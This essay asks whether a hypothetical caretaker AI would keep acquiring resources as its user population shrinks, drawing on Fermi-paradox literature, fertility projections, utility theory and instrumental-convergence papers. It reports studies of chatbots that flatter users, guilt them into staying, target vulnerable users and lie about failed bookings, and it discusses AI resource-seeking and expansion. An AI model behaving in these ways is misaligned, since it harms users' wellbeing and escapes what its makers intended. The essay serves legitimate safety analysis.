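# Would an AI that cares for a shrinking population of users still acquire resources?

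## What is a caretaker AI, and why does its use of resources matter?

A caretaker AI is a hypothetical, very capable artificial intelligence that controls its civilisation's infrastructure and whose goal is the wellbeing or engagement of a population of users. A user is anyone the AI must serve to meet that goal. The idea belongs partly to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where writers have wondered whether comfortable civilisations fade away, and partly to AI safety, the field that studies what very capable machines would do to achieve the goals people give them. Its use of resources matters to both fields. A machine that went on gathering energy and materials long after its users had enough might alter planets and perhaps stars, which astronomers elsewhere could notice. It would also concern AI safety researchers, because the machine's makers asked for care and not for industrial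 expansion.

In this scenario, a civilisation has automated its farms, factories, hospitals and power stations, along with the repair of the machines that run them, so nobody has to work. Most people spend their waking hours in simulated worlds, or with implants that produce pleasure directly, and the AI adjusts these to each person's taste. People are healthy and would call themselves content. They have few children, because raising a child takes years and the alternatives are so good, so each generation is smaller than the last. No war, plague or machine revolt contributes to the decline. After some centuries a few thousand people remain, then a few dozen, in cities that robots still sweep. The power stations keep running after the last person dies.

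### Dying out in comfort

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller described most of this story, though without the AI, in a four-page essay, *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2007). In his account, natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but the animals themselves respond to cues that used to go with reproductive success, such as rich food and attractive mates. Technology can improve a person's actual prospects of reproductive success, or it can supply the cues alone, which is usually cheaper. Soda costs less than fresh juice, and filming *Star Wars* is much easier than colonising the galaxy. Since this "fitness-faking" technology improves faster than people's resistance to it, Miller expects every technological species to go through a period of devoting more to its pleasures and less to its children. He calls this the Great Temptation and suspects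 that most intelligent species gradually die out because of it.

The essay's evidence is thin, mostly a list of consumer products and of the companies that hold the most patents. Miller also expects some people to keep having children. Differences in temperament are partly heritable, so lineages that dislike virtual entertainment and like children should outlast the rest. He predicts that these "practical-minded breeders" will inherit the earth. A civilisation reaches its last user only if something prevents those lineages from surviving.

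*Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) describes how technology that directly stimulates the brain's reward system could shrink a population through overdoses, poor self-care, loss of interest in reproduction, and artificial partners that replace human ones. The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. There are few human cases. One patient, who had electrodes implanted to treat chronic pain, stimulated herself throughout the day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. Turchin and Denkenberger expect AI to become the main provider of entertainment and to find whatever raises each person's reward response. They also expect a basic income to leave many unemployed people with time to fill.

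Even so, they think it "very unlikely" that reward stimulation alone would cause human extinction. It is hard to imagine everybody doing the same thing at the same time, and most people know about opiates but do not take them. Variety also gives some protection, since pursuing many different pleasures looks much like an ordinary life. Over the long run, natural selection favours people who resist. They worry instead that reward stimulation could contribute to social collapse, which might later lead to extinction.

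A competent caretaker would prevent most of the deaths on their list by stopping overdoses, feeding people who forget to eat and keeping hospitals open. But it would also lead more people to take up constant stimulation. Turchin and Denkenberger remark that people avoid it partly because it would kill them within days, and that some might choose it if they could count on food and care. The remaining route to extinction would be low fertility, which is slow.

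### How much weight the population figures can bear

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposed that depopulation is the general fate of intelligent species and estimated when and how fast the human population would shrink. If births and deaths per head stay constant, a population follows n(t) = n₀e^(gt), where n₀ is the starting number, t is time in years and g is the birth rate minus the death rate. When g is negative, the population shrinks by the same fraction every year. Dougan takes 2.1 births per woman as the level at which g is zero. He fitted a regression to the world's recorded fertility, which fell from a peak of 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and extended the curve. It reaches 1.5 in 2100 and levels off at about 1.35 in the 2200s. He then used these rates in a model that follows each generation through its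 childbearing years, so the total population keeps rising for decades after fertility drops. In this model, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084 and falls to 2 billion by 2200. In an extreme variant, fertility settles at 0.6 births per woman.

| People remaining | Year, at 1.35 births per woman | Year, at 0.6 births per woman |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2549 | 2273 |
| 1 million | 2700 | 2327 |
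| 10,000 | 3002 | 2434 |
| 100 | 3305 | 2541 |
| 1 | 3607 | 2647 |

The lower rows of the table add little information, because once the birth rate is fixed, nothing else in the model changes. The population falls tenfold about every 151 years at 1.35 births per woman, and about every 53 years at 0.6. The year 3607 is when the projected population reaches one. At 1.35 births, each generation is about 64 per cent the size of the last, so falling from ten billion people to one takes some fifty generations, all of which would have to make roughly the same choice about children. The regression behind this projection uses about sixty years of data.

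The trend is well supported for the near future. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, report that two-thirds of people live in countries where women have fewer than two children on average. They find that cohort fertility, the number of children that women born in a given period have over their lives, has not rebounded where it has fallen low. Policies to encourage births can change annual fertility figures considerably without much changing how many children women end up having. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think humanity is probably below replacement already. In data on 236 countries since 1950, they found 219 country-specific trends pointing down and none levelling off.

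None of this extends to the year 3000. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick do not know whether fertility will recover. Their best guess is a small rebound, but they add that AI, or a change in who makes up the population, could alter everything. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, modelled both recoveries and continued decline. They found that the size at which the world population would eventually settle depends on when fertility starts rising back towards replacement. A return to 2.1 births per woman at any point in those fifty generations would stop the decline. The small numbers at the end of the table are also doubtful because a small population can die of a threat that a larger one would survive, as Spears and Geruso (2023) point out in *With a Whimper*. Without protection, the last few thousand people might be gone well before the curve reaches one.

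Dougan does give reasons for ruling out a recovery, though they vary in quality. He writes that no advanced economy has reversed a falling fertility trend, and that payments to parents mostly bring forward births that would have happened anyway. He dismisses cloning and longer lives by predicting, without evidence, that people will rebel against artificial population growth on ethical grounds. Most interestingly, he considers whether hardship could reverse the decline. If a shrinking society became poorer, alternatives to raising children would lose some of their appeal and births might pick up again, so the population would swing up and down without vanishing. Dougan grants that this is possible, though he sees no evidence for it, and adds that machines and AI will keep life comfortable anyway. If hardship would bring births back, a caretaker AI would prevent that recovery by removing the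 hardship.

Miller's breeders could also decline in number. Suppose that women in a devout community average three children, but half the children leave and adopt the majority's habits. Each woman then has 1.5 successors inside the community, so it shrinks. Selection reverses the decline only if large families keep enough of their children in the community. A caretaker that offers every child a more entertaining life makes this harder but not impossible, and a single community that kept the caretaker out would be enough. The shrinking population is best taken as a premise about what could happen to some civilisations, and the dates as an illustration of how long it might take.

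### The empty sky

Miller and Dougan both wanted to explain why nobody has found an alien signal, probe or settled star system. The galaxy holds some hundred billion stars, and a species that multiplied and travelled could settle all of it in a few million years, a short time compared with the lifetimes of planets. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after Enrico Fermi, who is supposed to have asked fellow physicists where everybody was. Astronomers also speak of the Great Silence, a term that comes from David Brin.

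The economist Robin Hanson treated the puzzle as a question of probability. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from a suitable star system, through the first reproducing molecules, single cells, sex and tool-using animals, to a colonisation explosion that spreads visibly through space. Humanity is at the eighth. Since nothing in view seems to have completed the ninth, at least one step must be far less likely than it looks. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for the step or steps that stop nearly all dead matter from getting through. If the hard part was the origin of life, humanity has been lucky and its future is open, but if it comes after the invention of computers, humanity's prospects are poor. Hanson was sceptical of explanations that rely on how societies behave, because they have to hold almost without exception when a few dissenters who want to settle the stars are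 enough to fill a galaxy. He also anticipated Miller's proposal by nine years, arguing that "navel-gazing virtual reality addicts" would still want more matter and energy to run better computers, and would want to spread out as insurance against local disasters.

AI looks like a natural candidate for the filter. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that civilisations collapse within a century or two of adopting AI, before they can settle other planets. The visibility objection is that an AI which replaced its makers would spread and be seen. Hanson made the point in a parenthesis about an "unfriendly super-AI", and *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) develops it into a full argument. An AI that destroys its civilisation and goes on to use the resources of space is a form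 of expanding, lasting life, and we see no such life in the sky. Katja Grace's post *sia says ai is no big threat* argues in terms of Hanson's steps that a star whose AI goes on to reshape the reachable universe has passed the whole filter. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises the same difficulty against Garrett, who accepts that machines would be especially well suited to space travel. The objection doesn't depend on the AI being unfriendly, because a kind AI that expanded would be just as visible.

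So decline through pleasure doesn't by itself explain why the sky looks empty. If the machines expand, a distant astronomer could see the structures they build around stars whether or not anyone is alive inside. The story explains the silence only if the caretaker stays small, both while it has users and after they are gone. Dougan supposes that machines are mere tools and will stop operating when the last human dies. A reply to Hanson in the LessWrong discussion *What if post-singularity civilizations expand at the speed of light?* argues instead that an AI need not be visible if its goals don't involve acquiring resources rapidly. A caretaker with a local and shrinking job seems to fit that description, though a modest aim may not be enough to keep it quiet. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that AI-run industry could give up human-style conquest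 and still send durable probes and archives to nearby stars. Whether a caretaker would stay quiet depends on what its goal gives it reason to do.

### Goals and expected utility

An AI has a goal if its choices reliably steer towards some outcomes and away from others, whether or not it has feelings. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues only as a means. A caretaker AI pursues its users' wellbeing as a final goal, and electricity, spare parts and its own continued operation as instrumental goals. An agent drops an instrumental goal when it no longer serves a final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, including resources and survival.

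Few actions have certain results, so a theory of choice needs some way to compare gambles. The standard one gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which records how well the outcome serves the agent's final goals. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, and P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes that action. Suppose a caretaker can give a user a reliable treatment that yields 60 units of wellbeing, or an experimental one that yields 100 units with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. The expected utilities are 60 and 70. A maximiser, an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility, chooses the experimental treatment. A satisficer, which accepts any option above a set level, could choose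 either if the level were 50. The difference matters for resources because no level of expected utility is enough for a maximiser. It would build one more power station to raise expected utility by a millionth, provided that doing so sacrificed nothing the goal counts.

The first question is whether a caretaker AI that still has users would acquire more resources than their care requires. It might do so because resources are useful for almost anything, because a larger reserve makes success more certain, or because some distant danger might one day reach its users. The second question is whether, as those users become few and then none, its goal would lead it to stop, keep running, let everything decay, or make new users.

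## What might "serving users" mean as a goal, and how can it be bounded?

A caretaker AI that compares gambles by expected utility needs a number for every outcome, and the instruction to keep users well doesn't specify those numbers. Its makers would have to decide whether a thousand contented people are better than a hundred, whether one person's misery makes an outcome bad even if everyone else is well, and whether people born later count. Different answers give different goals, some of which have no upper limit.

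### Five versions of the goal

Suppose n users are alive on a given day, and user i has wellbeing wᵢ, which ranges from 0 (the worst life on the scale) to 1 (the best). Each version of the goal assigns the day a score U. The utility of a longer period is the sum of its daily scores.

- The total goal adds up the wellbeing of all users, whoever they are: U = Σ wᵢ.
- The average goal divides that sum by the number of users: U = (Σ wᵢ) / n.
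- The existing-users goal adds up wellbeing over a fixed list E of the people alive when the makers set the goal: U = Σ wᵢ for i in E. People born later are not on the list, and the dead add nothing.
- The minimum-standard goal is all or nothing: U = 1 if wᵢ ≥ L for every user, and otherwise U = 0. Here L is whatever level the makers consider acceptable.
- The engagement goal leaves wellbeing out and adds up hours of use: U = Σ hᵢ, where hᵢ is at most 24. A variant counts the number of users retained.

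The example has 100 users, all on the original list. Each has wellbeing 0.9 and spends 10 hours a day on the caretaker's entertainments, and L is 0.8. The top row of the table gives the scores for that day, and each row below it changes one thing about the situation.

| Situation | Total | Average | Existing-users | Minimum-standard | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users at 0.9 | 90 | 0.9 | 90 | 1 | 1,000 |
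| One of them falls to 0.5 | 89.6 | 0.896 | 89.6 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100 newcomers join at 0.6 | 150 | 0.75 | 90 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Only 10 of the 100 remain, still at 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| All 100 use it for 16 hours and fall to 0.7 | 70 | 0.7 | 70 | 0 | 1,600 |

If one user in a hundred is unhappy, the total barely changes, but the minimum-standard score falls to zero. The newcomers raise the total by two-thirds, even though they live worse than the original users. The average and minimum-standard scores are unchanged when nine-tenths of the population has gone. In a civilisation that declines over centuries, a caretaker with the existing-users goal has no users left once the founding generation dies, even if their descendants still live in its cities.

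In the last row, the users have lost a good part of their wellbeing and the engagement score has risen by 60 per cent.

### Engagement without wellbeing

Developers who want an AI to improve users' wellbeing might still give it the goal of increasing engagement, because hours of use are easy to count. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how this happens with today's language models. The benefits that matter, such as less regret or steady progress towards a person's aims, appear days or weeks after a conversation, and companies rarely observe them. Training therefore relies on immediate and plentiful signals, such as approval or continued use, and the models get better at producing those.

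Some developers have aimed at use directly. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a scoring model on people's past behaviour on the Chai chatbot platform, then used it to throw out replies that were likely to bore them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70 per cent longer and retention rose by more than 30 per cent. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) defines engagement at time t as the share of a group of users who are active around then:

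E(t) = (1 / |G|) × Σ Eᵤ(t)

Here |G| is the size of the group, and Eᵤ(t) is 1 if user u is active and 0 if not. This average can't exceed 1, which makes it suitable for comparing two chatbots. The engagement goal above is a sum, so it is closer to the goal of a company that wants more users as well as keener ones.

In April 2025, OpenAI had trouble with a signal of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal. The model began to flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive acts. Before the release, a small group of users had tried the update and liked it, but some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI released it anyway and began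 to withdraw it three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, drawing on New York Times reporting, adds that return rates had become key measures of success, and that one version of the update did best in tests because people came back more often.

The effect of such systems on people's wellbeing is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of one language model to make five variants, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking, and assigned 2,028 British adults among them. Participants talked to their variant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated the relationship-seeking variants 7.4 points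 more engaging on a 100-point scale, though the advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. These variants also left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and keener to seek AI companionship in future. Emotional and social health did not differ between the groups. Across the whole trial, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Because the researchers fixed the length of the sessions, the trial can't show what unlimited use would do. Its main result is that the relationship-seeking variants brought no benefit to emotional or social health, which is milder than the harm in the last row of the table.

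Studies of people's own habits tend to link heavier use to harm, but it is hard to separate cause from effect in them. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports on a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT. The heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but unhappy people may simply use it more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) controlled for how people felt at the start and still found that heavier use was associated with lower wellbeing later, through continued heavy use. The associations were tiny, with coefficients of −0.02 to −0.03.

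A chatbot can also get users to spend more time with it than they intended. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model chat with six companion apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies tried to keep the user there with guilt, pressure or hints of a secret. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 people who had just finished a 15-minute chat. On average, people stayed for 16 seconds after a plain goodbye and 98 seconds after the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. Curiosity explained much of that hint's effect, and anger helped to explain why people sent more messages across all the tactics. Enjoyment explained neither effect, but the 82 extra seconds would still count towards an engagement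 goal. Flourish's results suggest that the use of these tactics depends on what a company wants from its app, though this is evidence from only one app.

Harm of this kind may also fall on very few people, which makes it hard to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained a small safety-trained model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. Even when only 2 per cent of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Adding safety examples did little to prevent this, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings.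 In a booking task, however, the filter stopped the model from lying that a failed booking had gone through, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. The users were language models, and the researchers wrote the vulnerability into them, so the experiment shows how training responds to such people but doesn't measure how common they are.

A caretaker AI would have far more control over its users' surroundings than any of these chatbots. If its goal were engagement, it would have reason to make people healthy and contented only to the extent that this led them to spend more time with it.

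### Four kinds of bound

A bound limits how high a goal's score can go, or what counts towards it. A per-person cap limits how much any one user can add to the score. All five goals have such a cap in some form, because a person's wellbeing score can't exceed 1 and a day has only 24 hours.

Capping each person's wᵢ at 1 limits the total to n, but that doesn't bound the goal if n can grow without limit. Slightly more than T / 0.9 users at 0.9 would beat any target T. For example, 1,111,112 of them would beat a score of a million. For the hundred users in the example, perfecting every life would add 10 to the score, while adding twelve more users at 0.9 would add 10.8. The engagement goal has the same problem, since its ceiling, 24n, also grows with n.

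A cap on the whole limits the day's score. The minimum-standard goal has one, and so does the average goal, because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1. With m names on its list, the existing-users goal has a cap of m. Makers could also cap the total goal by writing U = min(Σ wᵢ, 90), and then no day could score higher than one with a hundred users at 0.9.

Even if each day's score is capped, an AI that adds up its daily scores can raise the total by lasting longer. If it scores 1 for each day it meets a minimum standard of care, the total reaches about 365,000 over a thousand years and can keep growing without limit. A deadline after which nothing counts would bound the total, and so would a discount that makes each day count slightly less than the one before. If each day counts 0.999 times as much as the previous day, daily scores of at most 1 can never add up to more than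 1 / (1 − 0.999), which is 1,000.

Time limits have a drawback, though. Anderson and colleagues treat the time horizon as one of the main choices in designing for wellbeing, because a system that considers only the current conversation has an incentive to please users rather than help them. A caretaker AI whose goal expired each midnight would have little use for a stockpile, but it also would not take into account whether tonight's entertainment made its users ill tomorrow.

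The last kind of bound restricts the goal to certain people or places. The existing-users goal does this by listing the users it covers, and makers could also count only users who live on the home planet. Such a bound limits whom the AI serves, but not how it serves them. A caretaker that serves a single city may still fetch metal from the asteroids if that would help.

*Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates how a goal can have several of these bounds and still cause problems. In its example, the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* is ordered to have a cauldron at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock. The order covers one place, ends at a set time and has a maximum score of 1. But the broomstick could destroy the world at five past one without lowering its score. Before one o'clock, it might also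 keep pouring if it could never be quite certain that the cauldron was full enough.

Arbital therefore also calls for limited effort, which depends on how the agent chooses between plans. The minimum-standard goal is what Arbital calls a satisficing utility function, which rates every outcome as either satisfactory or not, with nothing higher. A maximiser with such a goal will still look for the plan most likely to succeed, while a satisficer could stop at the first plan with an expected utility of, say, 0.95. A caretaker may therefore have a capped goal without a rule for when to stop searching, or the reverse.

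### Satiable and insatiable preferences

A preference is satiable if some attainable amount satisfies it completely, and insatiable if more would always be at least slightly better. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give oxygen as an example of a satiable preference. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't keep stockpiling canisters. Their examples of less satiable wants include wealth and the wish to improve the world.

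A goal can have a cap and still be insatiable. Suppose a user's wellbeing depends on the resources r that the caretaker spends on them:

w = r / (1 + r)

Nine units of resources give wellbeing of 0.9, 99 units give 0.99, and 999 units give 0.999. Wellbeing never reaches 1, so under the average goal one more unit always helps a little, even if only one user is left. If wellbeing instead reaches 1 at some finite level of care, the average goal is satiable. The minimum-standard goal is satiable in both cases, provided L is below 1. With L at 0.8, four units per user satisfy it.

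An actual AI would probably have several preferences at once, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mixture with one insatiable part is insatiable as a whole. To see why, combine two of the goals:

U = 1,000 × M + 0.01 × H

M is the minimum-standard score and H is the day's hours of use. Keeping everyone above the standard is worth as much as 100,000 hours, so in a small population the caretaker puts care first. Once M equals 1, however, the caretaker can gain nothing more from it and makes every remaining choice based on hours, even if the weight on hours is a hundred times smaller. In a large enough population, hours could even outweigh care, because the caretaker would let one user fall below the standard in return for more than 100,000 extra hours a day.

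Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* has a similar example, about an AI whose motives are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious in ways its developers never intended. Once the easy motives are satisfied, the ambitious ones drive its behaviour. Redwood Research adds that the AI could still lose what it has been given, so it remains much more averse to getting caught than a purely ambitious AI would be. A caretaker with the mixed goal above would likewise turn down a scheme for more hours if it put the standard at serious risk.

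Designers who worry about engagement tend to reward a mix of signals. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a chatbot whose training weighs signs of therapeutic progress and of a good relationship, so that retention alone isn't rewarded. This should discourage the chatbot from keeping people at the expense of their progress. But the goal would still not be satiable if longer retention kept raising the score after everyone was well.

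The argument about mixtures also requires the premise that no other part of the goal counts against acquiring more. If users value a dark night sky and the caretaker gives that enough weight, the harm from mirrors in orbit could outweigh the benefit of the extra hours. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that such conflicts are easy to avoid, since an AI can leave one place alone and take what it wants from the rest of the universe. This reply is plausible for a preference about the view from a city, but it fails for a preference that the caretaker take no more than it needs anywhere.

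They also think that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can't be satisfied. If an AI had 50 preferences, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being insatiable, the probability that at least one was insatiable would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Nobody knows the true figures, and preferences produced by the same training are unlikely to be independent. Even so, a designer who relies on satiable goals has to make sure that every one of them is satiable.

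In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the reasoning about sums as a simplification. The underlying prediction is that, in AI systems, planning that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning that pushes a little and stops, so training is unlikely to produce lasting restraint. They base this on what they regard as a recurring lesson of past research and cite no particular experiment. If they are right, developers could write down a satiable goal and still fail to build a caretaker that has it.

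The table lists the bounds each goal has as written above, before its makers add any others. The caps apply to a single day's score.

| Goal | Cap per person | Cap on the whole | Limit in time | Limit to people or places | Satiable on a given day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | None if n can grow | None | None | Not if n can grow |
| Average | Wellbeing of 1 | 1 | None | None | Only if wellbeing can reach 1 |
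| Existing-users | 1 | m, the number of people on the list | No date, but nobody counts after death | People on the list | Only if wellbeing can reach 1 |
| Minimum-standard | Nothing above L counts | 1 | None | None | Yes, if every user can reach L |
| Engagement | 24 hours | None if n can grow | None | None | Not if n can grow |

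## Does caring for users require ever more resources?

### The energy budget of care

Suppose a caretaker AI has 10 billion users and spends 10 kilowatts on each of them around the clock. That is roughly what an average American uses today, including a share of heating, transport and industry. It should cover food, medicine, robots and the computers behind the simulated worlds. The total is:

10¹⁰ users × 10⁴ watts per user = 10¹⁴ watts

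An AI that supplied ten billion users with 10 kilowatts each would need about 100 terawatts, or 0.06 per cent of the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the Earth. This is about five times as much power as humanity uses now, but the Sun's total output is nearly four trillion times larger than the AI's needs. At the same rate per user, ten million users would need a thousandth of the power, and a hundred users would need one megawatt. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts the sunlight on a square metre of land at around 10 million joules a day. With solar panels that capture a fifth of it, about four hectares would supply the last hundred users.

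Some of the caretaker's demand for power doesn't fall with the population. It has to run its own computers, and a factory for spare parts needs power whether it supplies a million hospitals or one. If this fixed demand is a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, it exceeds the users' own demand once fewer than 100,000 people are left. Total demand then levels off near a gigawatt, which is only a hundred-thousandth of what the caretaker needed at the start.

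The budget also assumes that 10 kilowatts is enough for anyone, but under the formula w = r / (1 + r), more resources always increase wellbeing. If 10 kilowatts is nine units, it gives each user a wellbeing of 0.9. If the population then falls to a thousandth of its size and the power stations keep running, each remaining user's share rises to 9,000 units and their wellbeing to 0.9999. As the population shrinks, the caretaker could therefore improve every remaining user's life each year without building anything.

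It would also gain less and less from building. With n users sharing a supply of R units, one more unit raises the total of their wellbeing by about:

n² / (n + R)²

The value of one more unit of resources starts at 0.01. When the population has fallen to a thousandth of its original size, that value is about 800,000 times smaller, but it stays above zero until the last user dies, so a maximiser would still take a free unit.

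### Why more might still help

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early argument that machines with harmless goals would pursue more than those goals seem to require. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes several "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including tendencies to protect oneself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the goal of winning at chess gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

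The same paper argues that agents will prefer to acquire resources quickly, because they can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. Both reasons are weak for a caretaker. It already controls its civilisation, so it has no rivals there, and whatever it builds will serve fewer people each year. At the rate of decline in Dougan's main projection, a power station that lasts fifty years would have fewer than half its original users by the time it closed.

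Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named instrumental convergence and gave the thesis its standard wording. It holds that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and resources. The thesis allows exceptions, since it covers many agents but not all.

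Bostrom considers a case close to the caretaker, a superintelligence without competitors. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to expect such an agent to stop acquiring resources once it has enough computing power for its own mind and some virtual reality. With mature technology, an agent can turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster thinking, backup systems and more lives. Acquiring more also takes very few resources, because the agent needs only one successful launch of a probe that can copy itself from local materials. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were worth very little. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to defend it, or to build computers that work out better ways of running it.

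This conclusion applies to an agent that can build probes with few resources and has no powerful rivals. Bostrom grants that other agents may find that expansion takes too many resources, or that somebody else has already taken what they would have collected. He also says that even an unrivalled superintelligence might not develop a technology if it foresaw no use for it, expected it to take more resources than it was worth, had values that forbade it, or feared that it would threaten the superintelligence's own stability. A caretaker that runs a fully automated civilisation could probably build the probes, so the main question is whether it would have any use for them.

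Distant resources become less useful as the population shrinks, but they may still be useful. By the formula above, when supply is ample, an extra unit of energy is worth a hundredth as much once the number of users has fallen tenfold, which takes 151 years in Dougan's main projection. To be worthwhile, a mission of that length would have to return more than a hundred times the energy it consumed, or more than ten times under the average goal. Machines that copy themselves might well manage that. But the energy has to arrive while somebody is still alive to benefit, which favours nearby asteroids over other stars.

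Merely caring less about the future would not have this effect. Bostrom points out that if an agent discounts the future at a constant rate, the discount reduces the value of the resources used to launch a probe millions of years from now as much as it reduces the value of what the probe collects. Their relative value stays the same, so the agent might never reach a date when it is better to stop.

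### When taking more is optional and when it is required

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tested Omohundro's argument in a mathematical model. They divide the universe into separate regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent assigns resources to the regions and chooses an action in each one, and the resources it has assigned determine which actions are available there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Here "resources" includes technology as well as matter and energy. At the end, the agent's score is the sum of the scores of the regions:

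U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₖ(sₖ)

In this formula, sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is how much the agent values that state. The agent knows exactly what every action will do and picks a plan with the highest final score.

An agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the agent's score. A caretaker whose goal mentions only its users would be indifferent to an empty star system. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it gives back all the resources it borrows and produces extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return more.

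Their first theorem concerns a cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent. If the agent's best plan leaves enough resources idle to carry out the cheap lunch, then at least one best plan includes taking something from that region. This is because adding the cheap lunch to a best plan that leaves the region alone changes nothing the agent cares about, so both plans get the same score. The model doesn't specify which one the agent will choose.

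The second theorem is stronger. Let u be the best score the agent can reach without taking anything from the region. If using the region's resources would allow a plan that scores more than u, then every best plan takes resources from the region. Any plan that leaves the region alone scores at most u, so it can't be the best.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general principle behind the first result. If an agent gains new options without giving anything up, and its old options remain as good as they were, the best result it can expect is at least as good as before, but may be no better. The paper adds that acquiring resources in practice takes time, changes the surroundings and may provoke a response, so its value depends on the situation.

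Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the difference with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently spoils that bit, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with at least as many 0s as there are bits in a single region, every best plan burns all the bits, or all but one, in each region the agent doesn't care about. But if all the bits in the regions it cares about are already 1, the energy has no use and nothing forces the agent to burn anything. A caretaker that has fully met its users' needs is in the same position, because extra resources would not let it do better.

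Whether it fails depends on the goal. Suppose the same hundred users each have nine units of resources and a wellbeing of 0.9, and an empty star system contains 9,000 more units. Each user would then have 99 units and a wellbeing of 0.99. The table assumes that the number of users stays at a hundred.

| Goal | Score with 900 units | Score with 9,900 units | Does the second theorem require taking them? |
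|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 90 | 99 | Yes |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Existing-users | 90 | 99 | Yes |
| Minimum-standard | 1 | 1 | No |
| Engagement | 1,000 hours | Between 1,000 and 2,400 hours | Only if the resources lead people to use it for longer |

If a person could benefit from at most nine units, the extra 9,000 would change nothing in the first three rows either. Nobody knows whether people with access to technology far beyond ours would stop benefiting from more care at some point.

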